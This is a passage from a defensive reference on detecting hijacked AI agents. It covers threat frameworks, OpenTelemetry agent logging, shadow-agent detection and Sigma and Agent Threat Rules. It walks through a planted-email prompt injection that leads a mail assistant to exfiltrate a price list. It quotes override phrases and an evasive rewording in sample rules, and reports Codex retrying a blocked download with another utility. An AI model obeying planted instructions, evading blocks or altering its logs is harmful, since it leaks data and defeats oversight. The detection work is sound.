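Several people have published tables that match OWASP entries with MITRE techniques, but the matched entries are not necessarily equivalent. mr-akuma's *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal project, groups Agent Goal Hijack with ATLAS's LLM Prompt Injection and ATT&CK's Obfuscated Files or Information. The grouping makes some sense because attackers often hide planted instructions, and the site says that it matches whole domains, not individual attacks. But a team that treated these entries as equivalent could count its certutil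 rule as protection against agent hijacking. That rule looks for a Windows program and would not detect an email with instructions for an AI assistant.

### The mail assistant in all three frameworks

When the hijacked mail assistant searches the mailbox and finds the price list, ATT&CK's closest match is Remote Email Collection. The October 2025 strategy for it is titled "Detect Remote Email Collection via Abnormal Login and Programmatic Access", but neither sign is much use here. There was no abnormal login, and programmatic access, meaning that software reads the mail instead of a person, happens every time anyone uses the assistant, so a rule on it would also fire on normal use.

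Sending the price list out resembles Automated Exfiltration, which has its own detection strategy. The difficulty is similar because sending files automatically is part of the assistant's job. The engineer can still use ATT&CK to find a useful source in the mail server's logs, which would confirm what was sent and to whom.

ATLAS fits the story much better. Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application covers the planted message and gives email as an example. A sub-technique on collecting data through an agent's tools covers the search, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation covers sending out the price list by email. The exfiltration entry also helps the engineer know where to look, because it places the stolen data in the tool's arguments. But it doesn't explain how to distinguish the attacker's inbox from a new customer's.

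OWASP's list classifies the whole theft as Agent Goal Hijack. An engineer can cite that entry to justify work on a rule, but has to divide the attack into steps before writing one.

| | ATT&CK | ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of an entry | An attacker's technique | An attacker's technique against AI systems | A type of risk in agents |
| Log to query | Log source and data component | None | None |
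| Pattern to look for | An analytic for each platform | At most a hint in the description | General advice on monitoring |
| Closest match for the theft | Remote Email Collection, Automated Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Agent Goal Hijack |
| What the engineer must add | The agent's records, and a way to tell theft from normal use | The log fields and the whole pattern | The steps of the attack, the log fields and the pattern |

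Even with all three, the engineer would still need to give the rule a way to connect the outside message with the later email, a list of addresses the firm has written to before, and evidence of whether the employee asked for the price list to be sent. A better description of the technique wouldn't provide that evidence.

### One catalogue or two?

MITRE keeps a separate framework, ATLAS, for attacks on AI rather than putting them all into ATT&CK. Cunningham and Dotter support this by arguing that traditional security models are still essential but don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The mail assistant example supports their argument, because nobody broke into anything and ATT&CK's description of mailbox theft fits the case badly. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, adds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks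 or treat them as a formality.

Maintainers can also update a separate catalogue more often. ATT&CK's last three major releases came out six months apart, while ATLAS has a new release every month. ATLAS's maturity labels also allow it to include attacks that have only worked in a laboratory. A catalogue limited to attacks that criminals had already used would have contained little about EchoLeak.

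One reason to extend ATT&CK is that attackers' methods may have changed little. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary, whose talk appears in the programme of MITRE ATT&CK's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, argues that attackers have used largely the same small set of techniques for years, and that new technologies make the change look bigger than it is. The OpenClaw cases partly support this. Hidden text on a web page was a new way in, but the attack then ran a script and contacted a remote server, much as older attacks do. MITRE mapped those incidents to ATLAS, but a SOC would find analytics for the script and the server contact in ATT&CK.

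Anthropic's study of banned accounts has little bearing on whether ATT&CK can describe the hijacking of someone else's agent, though it looks like stronger evidence. The account holders were using AI to attack others. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that their use of AI covered all 14 tactics ATT&CK had at the time. A good fit was likely from the start, because Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to map to ATT&CK.

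A better argument for a single catalogue is the work of keeping two consistent. In April 2026, MITRE ATT&CK split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026), but ATLAS still had the undivided tactic in July. The links between the catalogues can also be wrong. ATLAS links both Exploitation for Defense Evasion and Exploitation for Credential Access to ATT&CK's T1211, although ATT&CK has a separate technique, T1212, for the second. An engineer who followed the link from the credential entry would find analytics for the wrong attack.

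Teams can use ATLAS and ATT&CK together. *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), from the French security company Intrinsec, uses ATLAS for AI-specific techniques and ATT&CK for the rest of the intrusion. This division works well when a hijacked agent takes over a machine, because existing analytics apply as soon as the agent starts a program or reads a credential file. A theft like EchoLeak is handled badly, because nearly all of it falls under ATLAS, where there are no analytics to reuse.

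That gap matters more than the choice of catalogue. MITRE could write ATT&CK-style analytics for ATLAS's agent techniques and publish them in either catalogue. But an analytic has to refer to specific log records, so it would be useful to many organisations only if their agents recorded tool calls in much the same way.

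## What must be logged for a hijacking to be visible?

A hijacking is visible only if the logs connect what an agent did with what its user asked for and what outsiders wrote in the text it read. The logs must therefore include the arguments of each tool call, the user's request, and the source of every item the agent read. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, has fields for some of this data, but developers have to turn on the most useful ones and add any missing fields themselves. This logging doesn't help with agents that the security team doesn't know about.

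### Finding the agents

The team needs an inventory of its agents before it chooses a log format, because an unknown agent sends nothing to the SIEM. The inventory should list each agent's owner, the accounts and tools it uses, and where its records go. Employees make this harder by installing agents without asking. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half of the developers had at least one MCP server installed.

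Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that scans a Windows computer every hour for unapproved agents. A rule that flags any script that has an encrypted connection to an outside server and runs shell commands would catch agents, but it would also catch "npm install", which developers use all the time to download packages. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they do exactly the same things and differ only in identity, such as the service they connect to. For example, an agent that calls a language model has a twin that makes the same calls to a package index.

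Agent Detector therefore starts by checking whether a program is connected to a known model provider, and then whether that program also runs commands. It combines these results with other evidence, such as installed products, local model servers and configuration files that list MCP servers.

Canale and Soulis tested their tool on one laptop, with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which were twins of the agents. They ran each one five times and used the majority result. They compared the tool with a search for known program names and with two behavioural rules, one limited to scripting programs and one covering any program. The F1 score in the table combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

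| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 | Undefined |
| Behaviour, scripting programs | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and "npm install". That result is convincing because it follows from how the rules work. The perfect score is much weaker evidence, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the detector after seeing it fail on some of the same cases. Two of the twelve agents appeared in only three of the five runs. With so few cases, the true recall could be as low as 74%, and precision depends on how many twins the researchers chose to include.

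Agent Detector also benefited from scanning each agent within seconds of its start. A connection shows only a numeric address, and many model providers share their addresses with unrelated websites. The detector therefore identifies the provider from Windows' cache of recent name lookups, where entries expire quickly. In a separate experiment with four providers that share addresses, it could no longer identify any connection after 295 seconds, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open. Another agent, which called its model every ten seconds, appeared in only 15 of 40 randomly timed scans.

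The detector completely missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside Windows' built-in Linux environment, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay. Assistants that run entirely on a provider's servers, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, leave nothing on the laptop for the detector to find.

A scan like this can add agents to the inventory, but a clean result doesn't show that a computer has none. For hosted assistants, the firm's identity system is a better place to look, since an assistant can't read a mailbox until somebody gives it access. Neither source would reveal a hijacking. Agent Detector is designed not to read prompts, so it would report a hijacked agent and a healthy one identically. To tell them apart, the team needs records from the agent itself.

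### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common way to produce telemetry. Its semantic conventions standardize field names so that one query can work on records from different products. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* includes conventions for model calls, agents and MCP.

The basic unit is a span, which records one operation with its start, its end and named attributes. Spans from the same piece of work share a trace identifier, and each can point to the parent span that started it. In its simplest form, the theft of the price list would produce eight spans: one for the agent's whole task, four for its calls to the model, and three for the tools that read, searched and sent mail.

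- The agent span has the operation name `invoke_agent`. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, its attributes include the agent's identifier, name and version, and a conversation identifier that ties together everything in one session.
- A model span records the provider, the model requested, the model that actually answered, the number of tokens in and out, and the reason the model stopped. A reason such as "tool_calls" means that the model wanted to use a tool next.
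- A tool span has the operation name `execute_tool`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives it attributes for the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, and the call's arguments and result.
- An MCP span adds details of the protocol. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists the method, such as `tools/call`, along with the session identifier, the protocol version and the address of any resource involved.

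According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an agent and a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server produce two unconnected traces unless they share a trace identifier. An MCP proposal documents how a client can put that identifier in a request's metadata. The server can then attach its own span to the agent's trace, so an investigator can follow one call across both programs.

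Each attribute also has a requirement level, which matters more for security than the list of names. The operation name is the only attribute that every tool span must have. The tool's name is recommended. The arguments and the result are "Opt-In", meaning they are not logged until somebody turns them on. So are the user's messages, the model's replies, the system instructions and the descriptions of the available tools.

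With the default settings, the theft would leave eight spans containing times, token counts and the names of models and tools, but not the recipient, the attachment or any text from the planted message.

The optional fields would have helped in several of the documented cases. An EchoLeak investigator would need the list of retrieved documents, which retrieval spans can record with an identifier and relevance score for each. The system instructions field could have exposed HiddenLayer's changes to OpenClaw's prompts.

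OpenTelemetry lets developers leave content out, write it directly onto spans, or keep it in a separate store and put only a reference on the span. It recommends the separate store for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the store can have its own access rules. The edition published before the project reorganised its documents had no standard field for the reference, only a note to develop one, so each team would have had to define its own.

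The separate store can also preserve content for a SOC when the rest of the trace is lost. Many teams keep only a sample of their traces to save money, which is fine for measuring speed but could easily drop the one session in which a theft took place. OpenTelemetry recommends that the code for uploading content run even when sampling drops the span.

### Are the conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI aren't stable yet, although some secondary sources give a different impression. Business Tech Navigator, for example, presents them as a release that establishes a unified framework. The project's own documents on model calls and agents had the status "Development" and included advice on what libraries should do until a stable version exists. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* page now directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*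 (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026. When Wang checked the new repository on 21 August, it was still labelled "Development" and had no official release. The old definitions are now also labelled "deprecated", but Wang explains that this refers only to the move.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished, which matters because detection rules depend on exact field names. In version 1.37, `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`, and the chat history changed from one event per message to a few combined attributes. OpenTelemetry tells libraries that used version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old form by default. Two agents in the same firm can therefore use different names for the same field while both comply with the conventions.

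A rule that refers to the wrong field name never fires and produces no error, so the SOC may assume that nothing is wrong. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, includes silent failures among the reasons to care about a common standard. Wang advises teams to treat the attributes they produce as a versioned interface and to test them against the systems that receive them. A detection team could translate incoming fields into its own fixed names and make a known tool call after every update to check that the call's record still arrives with its arguments.

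Adding the conventions to an agent also takes continuing work. In a November post, OpenTelemetry (2026) says developers have to find places to attach the recording code in each framework, map its operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. A product that "supports OpenTelemetry" may still not log the mail assistant's tool calls.

### What a security team has to add

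The conventions cover what people running an application need to know, such as which step was slow and which model costs the most. But the attribute lists for agent and tool spans have no dedicated fields for several things that someone investigating a possible hijacking needs to know.

The log must show who authorised the agent to act. An agent's identifier shows which assistant sent the mail, but not which employee it was working for or who gave it permission to send mail. The log may include the task, because the user's request is part of the model's input, but logging that input is optional. Without it, a team has no record of what the user asked for, which is the one fact that distinguishes the theft from a normal task.

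The origin of the text is harder to record. OpenTelemetry's format gives each message in the model's input a role, such as "user" or "tool". An email that the agent opened has the role "tool", whether it came from a colleague or a stranger. Developers would need to add the sender and a trust level when the mail tool returns the message, because the mail system still has the sender's details then. If the agent saves text from the email to memory, the sender and trust level have to be saved with it. OpenClaw's memory didn't allow for this.

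Even with good labels, the log cannot show which sentence made a language model call a tool, because the model combines all the text it receives. The log can only show that the agent had read an outsider's message before it sent the file.

The log should also include the policy decision on each call, meaning whether a control allowed it, blocked it or asked the user. An approval given after reading the recipient's address is fairly good evidence that the user wanted the message sent. A standing permission such as Claude Desktop's "Always Allow" is very weak evidence of that, so the log has to distinguish between the two. The program that runs an agent often has this information already. For example, Wang describes TrueFoundry's TrueForge, which produces events for approvals as well as for model messages and tool responses.

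Finally, when one agent gives a task to another, nested spans show which agent called which, but not what authority was passed on with the task. If the mail assistant asks a research agent to look up a supplier, the research agent's record should still lead back to the employee and to the limits of the original request. Traces also miss influence that doesn't go through a call. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left notes for one another in a package store, and parent and child spans would not link the agent that wrote a note to the one that read it.

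### One record for the mail assistant

The table below is an invented record of the hijacked assistant sending the price list. Names that begin with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry. The firm's developers would have to add those that begin with `firm`.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | 08:42:17 on 1 December | Every span | Putting the steps in order |
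| Trace and parent span | Trace 71, parent span 1 | Every span | Finding the earlier read and search |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | execute_tool | Required | Separating tool calls from model calls |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | send_mail | Recommended | Identifying the action |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | mail-assistant-04 | Copied from the agent span | Looking the agent up in the inventory |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | conv-5512 | Copied from the agent span | Collecting the whole session |
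| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | An outside address, with price-list.xlsx attached | Opt-in | Showing what left the firm, and where it went |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Accepted, mail server number 90177 | Opt-in | Matching the call to the mail server's log |
| `firm.user.id` | The employee's account | Added | Showing whose authority the agent used |
| `firm.user_request` | "Summarise this morning's unread messages" | Added, from the model's input | Comparing the action with the task |
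| `firm.outside_content` | Message 3308, external sender, untrusted | Added by the mail-reading tool | Finding the planted text |
| `firm.policy.decision` | Allowed by standing permission, user not asked | Added | Showing whether a person approved the call |
| `firm.delegation` | Employee, then mail assistant | Added | Tracing authority through several agents |

An analyst can easily use the mail server number to compare the call with the server's own entry for message 90177, which would reveal a hidden recipient like the one in the ATLAS example.

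If the employee had really asked for the price list to be sent, only the `firm.user_request` row would be different, apart from times and identifiers.

The record contains the request itself rather than a yes-or-no field for "requested by user". Filling in that field would require a judgment, and the most convenient way to get one is from the model that the attacker has just misled. Even the full request won't always show whether the user asked for an action. "Deal with my unread mail" might reasonably include sending a customer a price list. An analyst would then have to ask the employee, but the record at least shows whom to ask and about which message.

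### Which logs are the minimum?

Sending a file by email is an ambiguous technique. It poses the same problem as the behavioural twins on developers' laptops, and Canale and Soulis's argument about those twins also applies to the mail assistant.

If two programs look identical in everything a detector can observe, the detector must give both the same verdict. When one is an agent and the other is ordinary software, it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on the software. The same limit applies to the theft and the session in which the employee asked for the file to be sent. Both sessions contain the same tool calls with the same arguments, so no rule that uses only tool calls can separate them. The team has to log an additional field that differs between the two sessions.

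Minimum telemetry requirements turn this into a method. For a given technique, an engineer looks for the smallest set of logs that could distinguish an attack from normal use. Six metrics help to compare the candidates. For agent logs, they can be understood as follows:

- *Fidelity* is how accurately and fully the log records the action.
- *Noise* is how much harmless activity in the log looks the same.
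- *Timeliness* is how soon the record is available.
- *Robustness* is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or alter the record.
- *Coverage* is how many of the relevant systems and variants of the technique the log includes.
- *Context* is how much the log reveals about the circumstances, such as who acted and why.

The ratings below apply these metrics to the theft of the price list through a hosted mail assistant. They are this reference's own illustration, not measurements. Identity logs record sign-ins and permissions, while endpoint events record what programs do on an employee's computer.

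| Metric | Agent traces | Identity logs | Endpoint events | Network logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | High with arguments, low without | Low, no individual messages | Low, the assistant runs elsewhere | Low, the traffic is encrypted |
| Noise | High, assistants send mail all day | Low for new permissions | High | High |
| Timeliness | Good if the agent sends spans as it works | Poor, the permission may be months old | Good | Good |
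| Robustness | Low if the agent can change its own records | High | Medium, lower if an attacker becomes administrator | High |
| Coverage | Only agents with recording switched on | Every agent with its own account or permission | Only managed computers | Only traffic that crosses the firm's network |
| Context | High with the request and content sources | Who granted which access | Which program started which | The destination |

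Of the four sources, only agent traces could contain the user's request in this theft, so the minimum has to include them, with recording of arguments and content sources turned on. Their main weaknesses are robustness and coverage. Identity logs partly make up for the poor coverage by revealing assistants that have access to mailboxes but send no traces. The mail server's log, which isn't one of the four, is a useful check on what the agent actually sent.

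A coding agent on a developer's laptop would get different ratings. Endpoint events would have high fidelity there, since they record the commands the agent runs and the programs those commands start. They can also connect a program to the agent responsible for it. During one trial, Agent Detector correctly attributed a test program to the AI coding agent that Canale and Soulis were using to run their experiment, and they had to change their set-up as a result.

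Network logs could be more useful against an attack like EchoLeak, which sent data out in a web address. But encryption often hides everything except the server's name unless the firm decrypts its own traffic.

### Private data

A useful agent log contains private data. OpenTelemetry warns that the fields for model input and output are likely to include personal information. For a mail assistant, the input is people's correspondence. If the log stores arguments and results in full, the stolen price list will also be in the SOC's records, where more people may be able to read it than in the original mailbox.

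Canale and Soulis's tool never reads prompts or files, removes passwords and access keys, and keeps only the server's name from a configured address. Even so, they advise employers in the European Union to assume that they need a data protection impact assessment to use it, and they point out that its hourly findings add up to a timeline of when somebody works with an agent. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and firms with at least fifty employees must also consult the works council. A firm that records full prompts collects much more, so it should expect at least the same duties.

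Some products can remove content from traces before exporting them. Wang describes a TrueFoundry option that deletes inputs and outputs from exported spans but keeps token counts, response times and model details. That suits a team investigating slow responses, but a security team using the same export would lose the request and the planted message. The two teams probably need separate feeds with different access.

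### Volume, hashes and how long to keep content

Agent logs also grow faster than the sessions they describe, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. Suppose a session has 20 model calls, and each adds 2,000 tokens of new text. The first input contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the last 40,000. A log that stores every input in full keeps 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 20) = 420,000 tokens, although the session has only 40,000 tokens of unique text.

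OpenTelemetry lets recording software cut off long messages to save space, but this risks losing an instruction planted at the end of a long email. Storing each item once and referring to it afterwards would save more space in this example, about nine tenths, without losing anything.

A hash is a natural way to make such a reference. If the log keeps a hash of each item the agent read, an investigator who finds a suspicious email can check whether the agent read the same text and search other sessions for exact copies. But a hash is a poor substitute for the content, because an analyst can't read an attacker's instructions from it and an attacker can defeat the search by varying the wording. Hashes of short values also don't protect privacy very well. Anyone with a list of employees' addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

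The best compromise for most firms is probably to keep the structured record with its hashes for a long time, and the full text for a shorter time in a store that few people can open. An email may still exist on the mail server, so logging its message ID can be enough. A web page's owner can change it after the attack, so the firm needs its own copy of what the agent saw.

The shorter retention period must still be long enough to preserve the earliest evidence of an attack. In the Cline case, a store that deleted content after two weeks would have lost that evidence before the malicious release came out. Poisoned memory could require an even longer period, because the harmful text may date from a much earlier session.

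### Logs that the agent can alter

The code that produces the spans often runs inside the agent's own program. If the agent can run commands with the same permissions, a hijacker may be able to make it edit a local log file or turn off recording. The agent's own account of its work is even less reliable, and the mail assistant's summary has no value as evidence.

It helps to send each span to a separate system as soon as the operation it records ends, using an account that can add records but not change or delete them. A hijacked agent could still stop later records or send false ones, but it couldn't remove the earlier record of the message that redirected it.

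A second record from another system makes false entries easier to notice. Firms can route an agent's model calls and MCP calls through a gateway, a server that forwards and logs them. Wang notes that a gateway logs only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses tools the agent runs locally. Records from the agent's own program can cover those tools. If the mail server shows a message sent from the assistant's account with no matching tool span, either the recording failed or someone used the account without going through the assistant, and both deserve investigation.

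The SIEM should also check who sent a record. Canale and Soulis found that any program running as the user could write an entry in the Windows log under Agent Detector's name. They recommend accepting scan results only from the Windows system account. An agent's spans need a similar check, or a hijacked agent could submit records under another agent's name.

Missing records can be evidence too. An empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting, according to a November 2026 post on the OpenTelemetry blog. Agent Detector writes a summary after each scan, so Canale and Soulis treat more than a day without a summary from a computer as a reason for an alert. A mail assistant may have nothing to do all weekend, so missing records are weaker evidence of a problem. Its developers could have it send a small regular signal and number its records so that a gap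 in the sequence is visible.

Even a complete, unaltered log carries a risk, because it preserves the instructions in the planted message. Hugging Face used language models to sort through its telemetry, and other SOCs will do the same because the traces are too long for people to read. Those models will read text that an attacker wrote to redirect a model, so they should have no tools that can change the logs or send anything out.

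## How is a detection rule for an agent written and tested?

An engineer can write a rule for an agent in Sigma, a format many teams already use, provided the agent's log has the right fields. For a theft like that of the price list, the most useful rule detects a session in which the assistant reads an outsider's message, then fetches private data, then contacts somebody new. Simpler rules look for one suspicious phrase or action, but they miss the theft or fire on ordinary agents. Testing has to show that a rule works on attacks its author hasn't seen and still works in the SIEM that will run it.

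### The parts of a Sigma rule

A Sigma rule is a short text file. SigmaHQ, which publishes more than 3,000 rules, says the format suits any type of log. A converter translates each rule into the query language of a particular SIEM, so teams that use different SIEMs can share the same rules.

The certutil rule shows the main parts:

- The *log source* is the stream of records that the rule reads, here records of programs starting on Windows.
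- The *selections* are patterns. One matches if the program's filename is certutil.exe, or if the original name stored inside the file is, which catches a renamed copy. The other matches "-encode" in the command line.
- The *condition* combines the selections. This rule requires both.
- The *known false positives* are notes for the analyst who receives the alert.

Engineers write exclusions as a negative condition, "selection and not filter". Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U describe a rule that alerts when someone deletes an important scheduled task. Microsoft Defender upgrades delete and re-create such tasks, so a maintainer added a filter to exclude machine accounts.

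A correlation rule joins several records. The engineer lists the basic rules to combine, sets a time window and names a field that the records must share. SigmaHQ's *Sigma correlation rules specification* allows four types:

| Type | When it alerts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `event_count` | One kind of event happens many times | Ten failed sign-ins from one address |
| `value_count` | One field takes many different values | One account signs in from five countries within ten minutes |
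| `temporal` | Several kinds of event happen within the window, in any order | A new account and a new access key for the same user |
| `temporal_ordered` | Several kinds of event happen in a set order | A user turns off the antivirus program, then downloads a program |

Not every SIEM supports every type. Graylog's *Sigma Rules*, the source of three of these examples, lists support for all but `temporal`.

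### A phrase in the mail

The simplest rule for the mail assistant searches the text that its mail-reading tool returns. This invented example uses OpenTelemetry's field names:

```yaml
title: Instruction-override phrase in mail read by an agent
logsource:
  product: mail-assistant
detection:
  selection:
    gen_ai.tool.name: read_mail
    gen_ai.tool.call.result|contains:
      - 'ignore previous instructions'
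      - 'ignore all previous instructions'
  condition: selection
falsepositives:
  - Newsletters and training material about prompt injection
level: low
```

The rule catches an attacker who copies a well-known phrase, and it can alert before the assistant has done anything, but it misses nearly all other attackers. Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of detection rules for agents, gives "please set aside the guidance you were given earlier" as a rewording that evades such a pattern. A planted message may not need to mention earlier instructions, since it could present sending the price list as the next step in answering an enquiry.

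An alert from this rule also doesn't show that the assistant obeyed the message. A security newsletter sent to an employee would trigger the rule whenever an article quoted the phrase.

False positives are a bigger problem for coding agents because these agents read so much text about software. The example rule published by Agent Threat Rules includes the phrase it matches in its test cases, so a version of the rule for file-reading tools would fire when a coding agent opened the rule's file.

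### An agent that starts a shell

The second rule ignores wording and looks for one action. Suppose the engineering firm runs the mail assistant on its own Linux server. The assistant has no reason to open a shell, the program that runs typed commands, so the firm could alert whenever it does:

```yaml
title: Mail assistant starts a shell
logsource:
  product: linux
  category: process_creation
detection:
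  selection:
    ParentImage|endswith: '/mail-assistant'
    Image|endswith:
      - '/bash'
      - '/sh'
  condition: selection
falsepositives:
  - Maintenance scripts
level: high
```

This rule could catch an attack like HiddenLayer's on OpenClaw, whatever wording the attacker used. But it checks only the direct parent process, so it would miss a shell that the assistant started through another program. It would also miss the theft of the price list, which involves no new process.

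The same rule would be useless on a developer's laptop, because coding agents start shells all day. More specific rules have trouble there too. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of alerts in June 2026 from Windows computers, focusing on activity that began with AI agents. Among rules that block activity, credential-access rules made up 56.2% of hits, counted by unique machines, and suspicious-execution rules another 28.8%. These shares don't show how many agents set off a rule.

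One credential rule fires when a program decrypts data saved by a web browser. Sophos traced many of its hits to an add-on that lets Claude Code operate a browser, and this activity was almost certainly harmless. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official website with certutil, and Sophos' software blocked it. After several more attempts, Codex switched to bitsadmin, another Windows utility that attackers use for downloads, and a different rule blocked that. Trying one tool after another used to be a good sign of a human intruder, but here Codex did it while trying to install Python.

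Excluding the coding agent from these rules would hide attacks that hijack it, because a hijacked agent has the same program name and parent process as an uncompromised one. Sophos recommends tuning some rules for known agent behaviour and leaving others unchanged where the action is risky whoever starts it. A narrow exclusion, such as one for a particular add-on decrypting browser data, is safer than one for everything the agent does.

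Rules that judge the agent's tool calls one at a time have a similar problem, because a single call doesn't show who wanted it made. *AgentTrust* (2026) lists errors made by a set of 170 such rules. In one, the rules allowed an upload to a web server as low risk when it should have gone to a person for review.

### Three steps in one session

The third rule uses the order of the assistant's actions. It combines three basic rules, each too common to justify an alert alone:

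- `outside_message_read` matches a call to the mail-reading tool that returns a message from an external sender.
- `private_item_fetched` matches a search or file-reading call that returns something marked confidential.
- `mail_to_new_recipient` matches a call to the sending tool with an address to which nobody at the firm has written before.

A correlation rule then joins them:

```yaml
title: Private data fetched and new recipient contacted after outside mail
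correlation:
  type: temporal_ordered
  rules:
    - outside_message_read
    - private_item_fetched
    - mail_to_new_recipient
  group-by:
    - gen_ai.conversation.id
  timespan: 1h
level: high
```

The `group-by` line restricts the match to a single session. Without it, the SIEM could combine one employee's supplier enquiry with another employee's search and a third employee's email.

The basic rules need a sender label, which developers have to add to the mail tool's output, and a confidentiality mark from the document store. They also need a separate program that compares each address with the firm's sent mail, because a basic Sigma rule can't keep a record of past recipients.

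With those fields in place, the rule catches the theft whatever the wording or language of the attacker's message.

The rule as written would miss a theft if the employee opened the price list before asking for a summary of the mail, because the private data would already be in the session when the assistant read the hostile message. The engineer could add a second rule with the first two steps reversed. A single rule of the unordered type would cover both cases, but it would also fire if the email to a new recipient went out before the assistant had read anything suspicious.

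The rule can also miss a delayed instruction, which may fall outside the time window, and poisoned memory, which may take effect in a different session. It would miss the GitHub demonstration too, because the private data went to a repository that the user already owned. A rule for that agent needs a different last step, such as a write to a public repository.

False alarms are the larger problem, because the rule also fires when the employee asked for the price list to be sent. The firm could exclude emails whose recipient the employee specifically approved. An analyst has to check the logged request for the rest.

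Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules* describes sequence rules that can alert when an expected event is missing, such as the logout after a login. A firm could use the same feature to find emails sent to new recipients without prior approval.

Coding agents can complete the three steps during ordinary work, because they read web pages, open private code and contact package registries. A rule for these agents therefore needs a narrower definition of "new destination", such as a new address that receives data from the agent.

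Some evidence suggests that sequence rules can produce few enough false positives to be usable. *Evaluation Results*, published from the GitHub account prodnull, reports a test on 208,127 real coding-agent sessions. One sequence rule produced five false positives, or 0.0024%, and another produced none. These rates are very low, but a rule that never fires would also produce no false positives, so the same rules also need to be tested on attacks.

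Some rule formats made for agents support sequences of events from the start. Superagent's *Creating rules* requires each rule to be either a test of one event or an ordered sequence. Blocking is off by default, so a team can see how often a new rule fires before it can interrupt anyone's work.

### Agent Threat Rules

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open format modelled on Sigma. Its maintainer, Adam Lin, argues in the repository that Sigma has no built-in way to describe a model's input and output or the arguments of a tool call. Sigma rules can still read this data if a firm logs it, as the examples above show. ATR's practical advantage is that it standardises where to look for this data and comes with rules already written.

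Each ATR rule specifies the kind of material it inspects, which may be a model's input, a tool call's arguments, an agent's configuration or a skill file (the instructions in a downloadable add-on). Most of the detection uses regular expressions, which are patterns that match sets of similar strings. An engine can run the rules inside the agent as well as in a SIEM. For example, a plugin for the agent framework ADK checks the user's message, the complete request to the model and every tool call, and can stop the agent when a rule matches.

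The repository for version 3.5.0, from June 2026, lists 652 rules. The largest groups are prompt injection (223), agent manipulation (106) and context exfiltration (104). The project measures recall by running its rules over public collections of hostile prompts. The table compares those results with the May figures in Socket's *agent-threat-rules*, a copy of the project's documentation for version 3.0.5.

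| Test collection | Samples | Recall, May | Recall, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks found online | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| garak, all types of attack | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The project often cites its high score on garak's jailbreaks, but they probably don't test how well it detects unseen attacks. The score fell between May and June because the project retired a single rule, which was written for a variant of one garak jailbreak.

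The low scores have two causes. AdvBench consists of plain requests for harmful help, which ATR isn't meant to detect. PromptBench and PromptInject contain rewordings, and the project acknowledges that its patterns can't match them.

The number of rules is a poor guide to recall. ATR gained about 200 rules between the two versions, but the results hardly changed. Many of the new rules concern data theft and poisoned tools, which these collections barely test, so they may be useful in ways the published figures don't show.

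ATR's false-positive rate depends on the setting. The default setting, which runs all but the retired rules, flagged about 9% of 65,000 harmless samples. The strictest setting, which runs only mature rules and adds a check on the text's meaning, flagged about 0.24%. If those rates held for email, an assistant that read 1,000 harmless messages a day would produce about 90 alerts on the default setting and two or three on the strictest.

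The strict setting also catches fewer attacks. Agent Threat Rules reports its per-collection results for the default setting, so a buyer can't expect the 97.2% recall and the 0.24% false-positive rate from the same setting.

The repository's table of results also lists a false-positive rate of 0.0% for most collections. Those collections contain only attacks and no harmless samples, so the rate is undefined, and the project records it as zero. On one mixed collection of 850 samples, the default rules had a false-positive rate of 0.25%, compared with 9% on the larger harmless set. The difference shows how much the rate depends on the choice of harmless examples.

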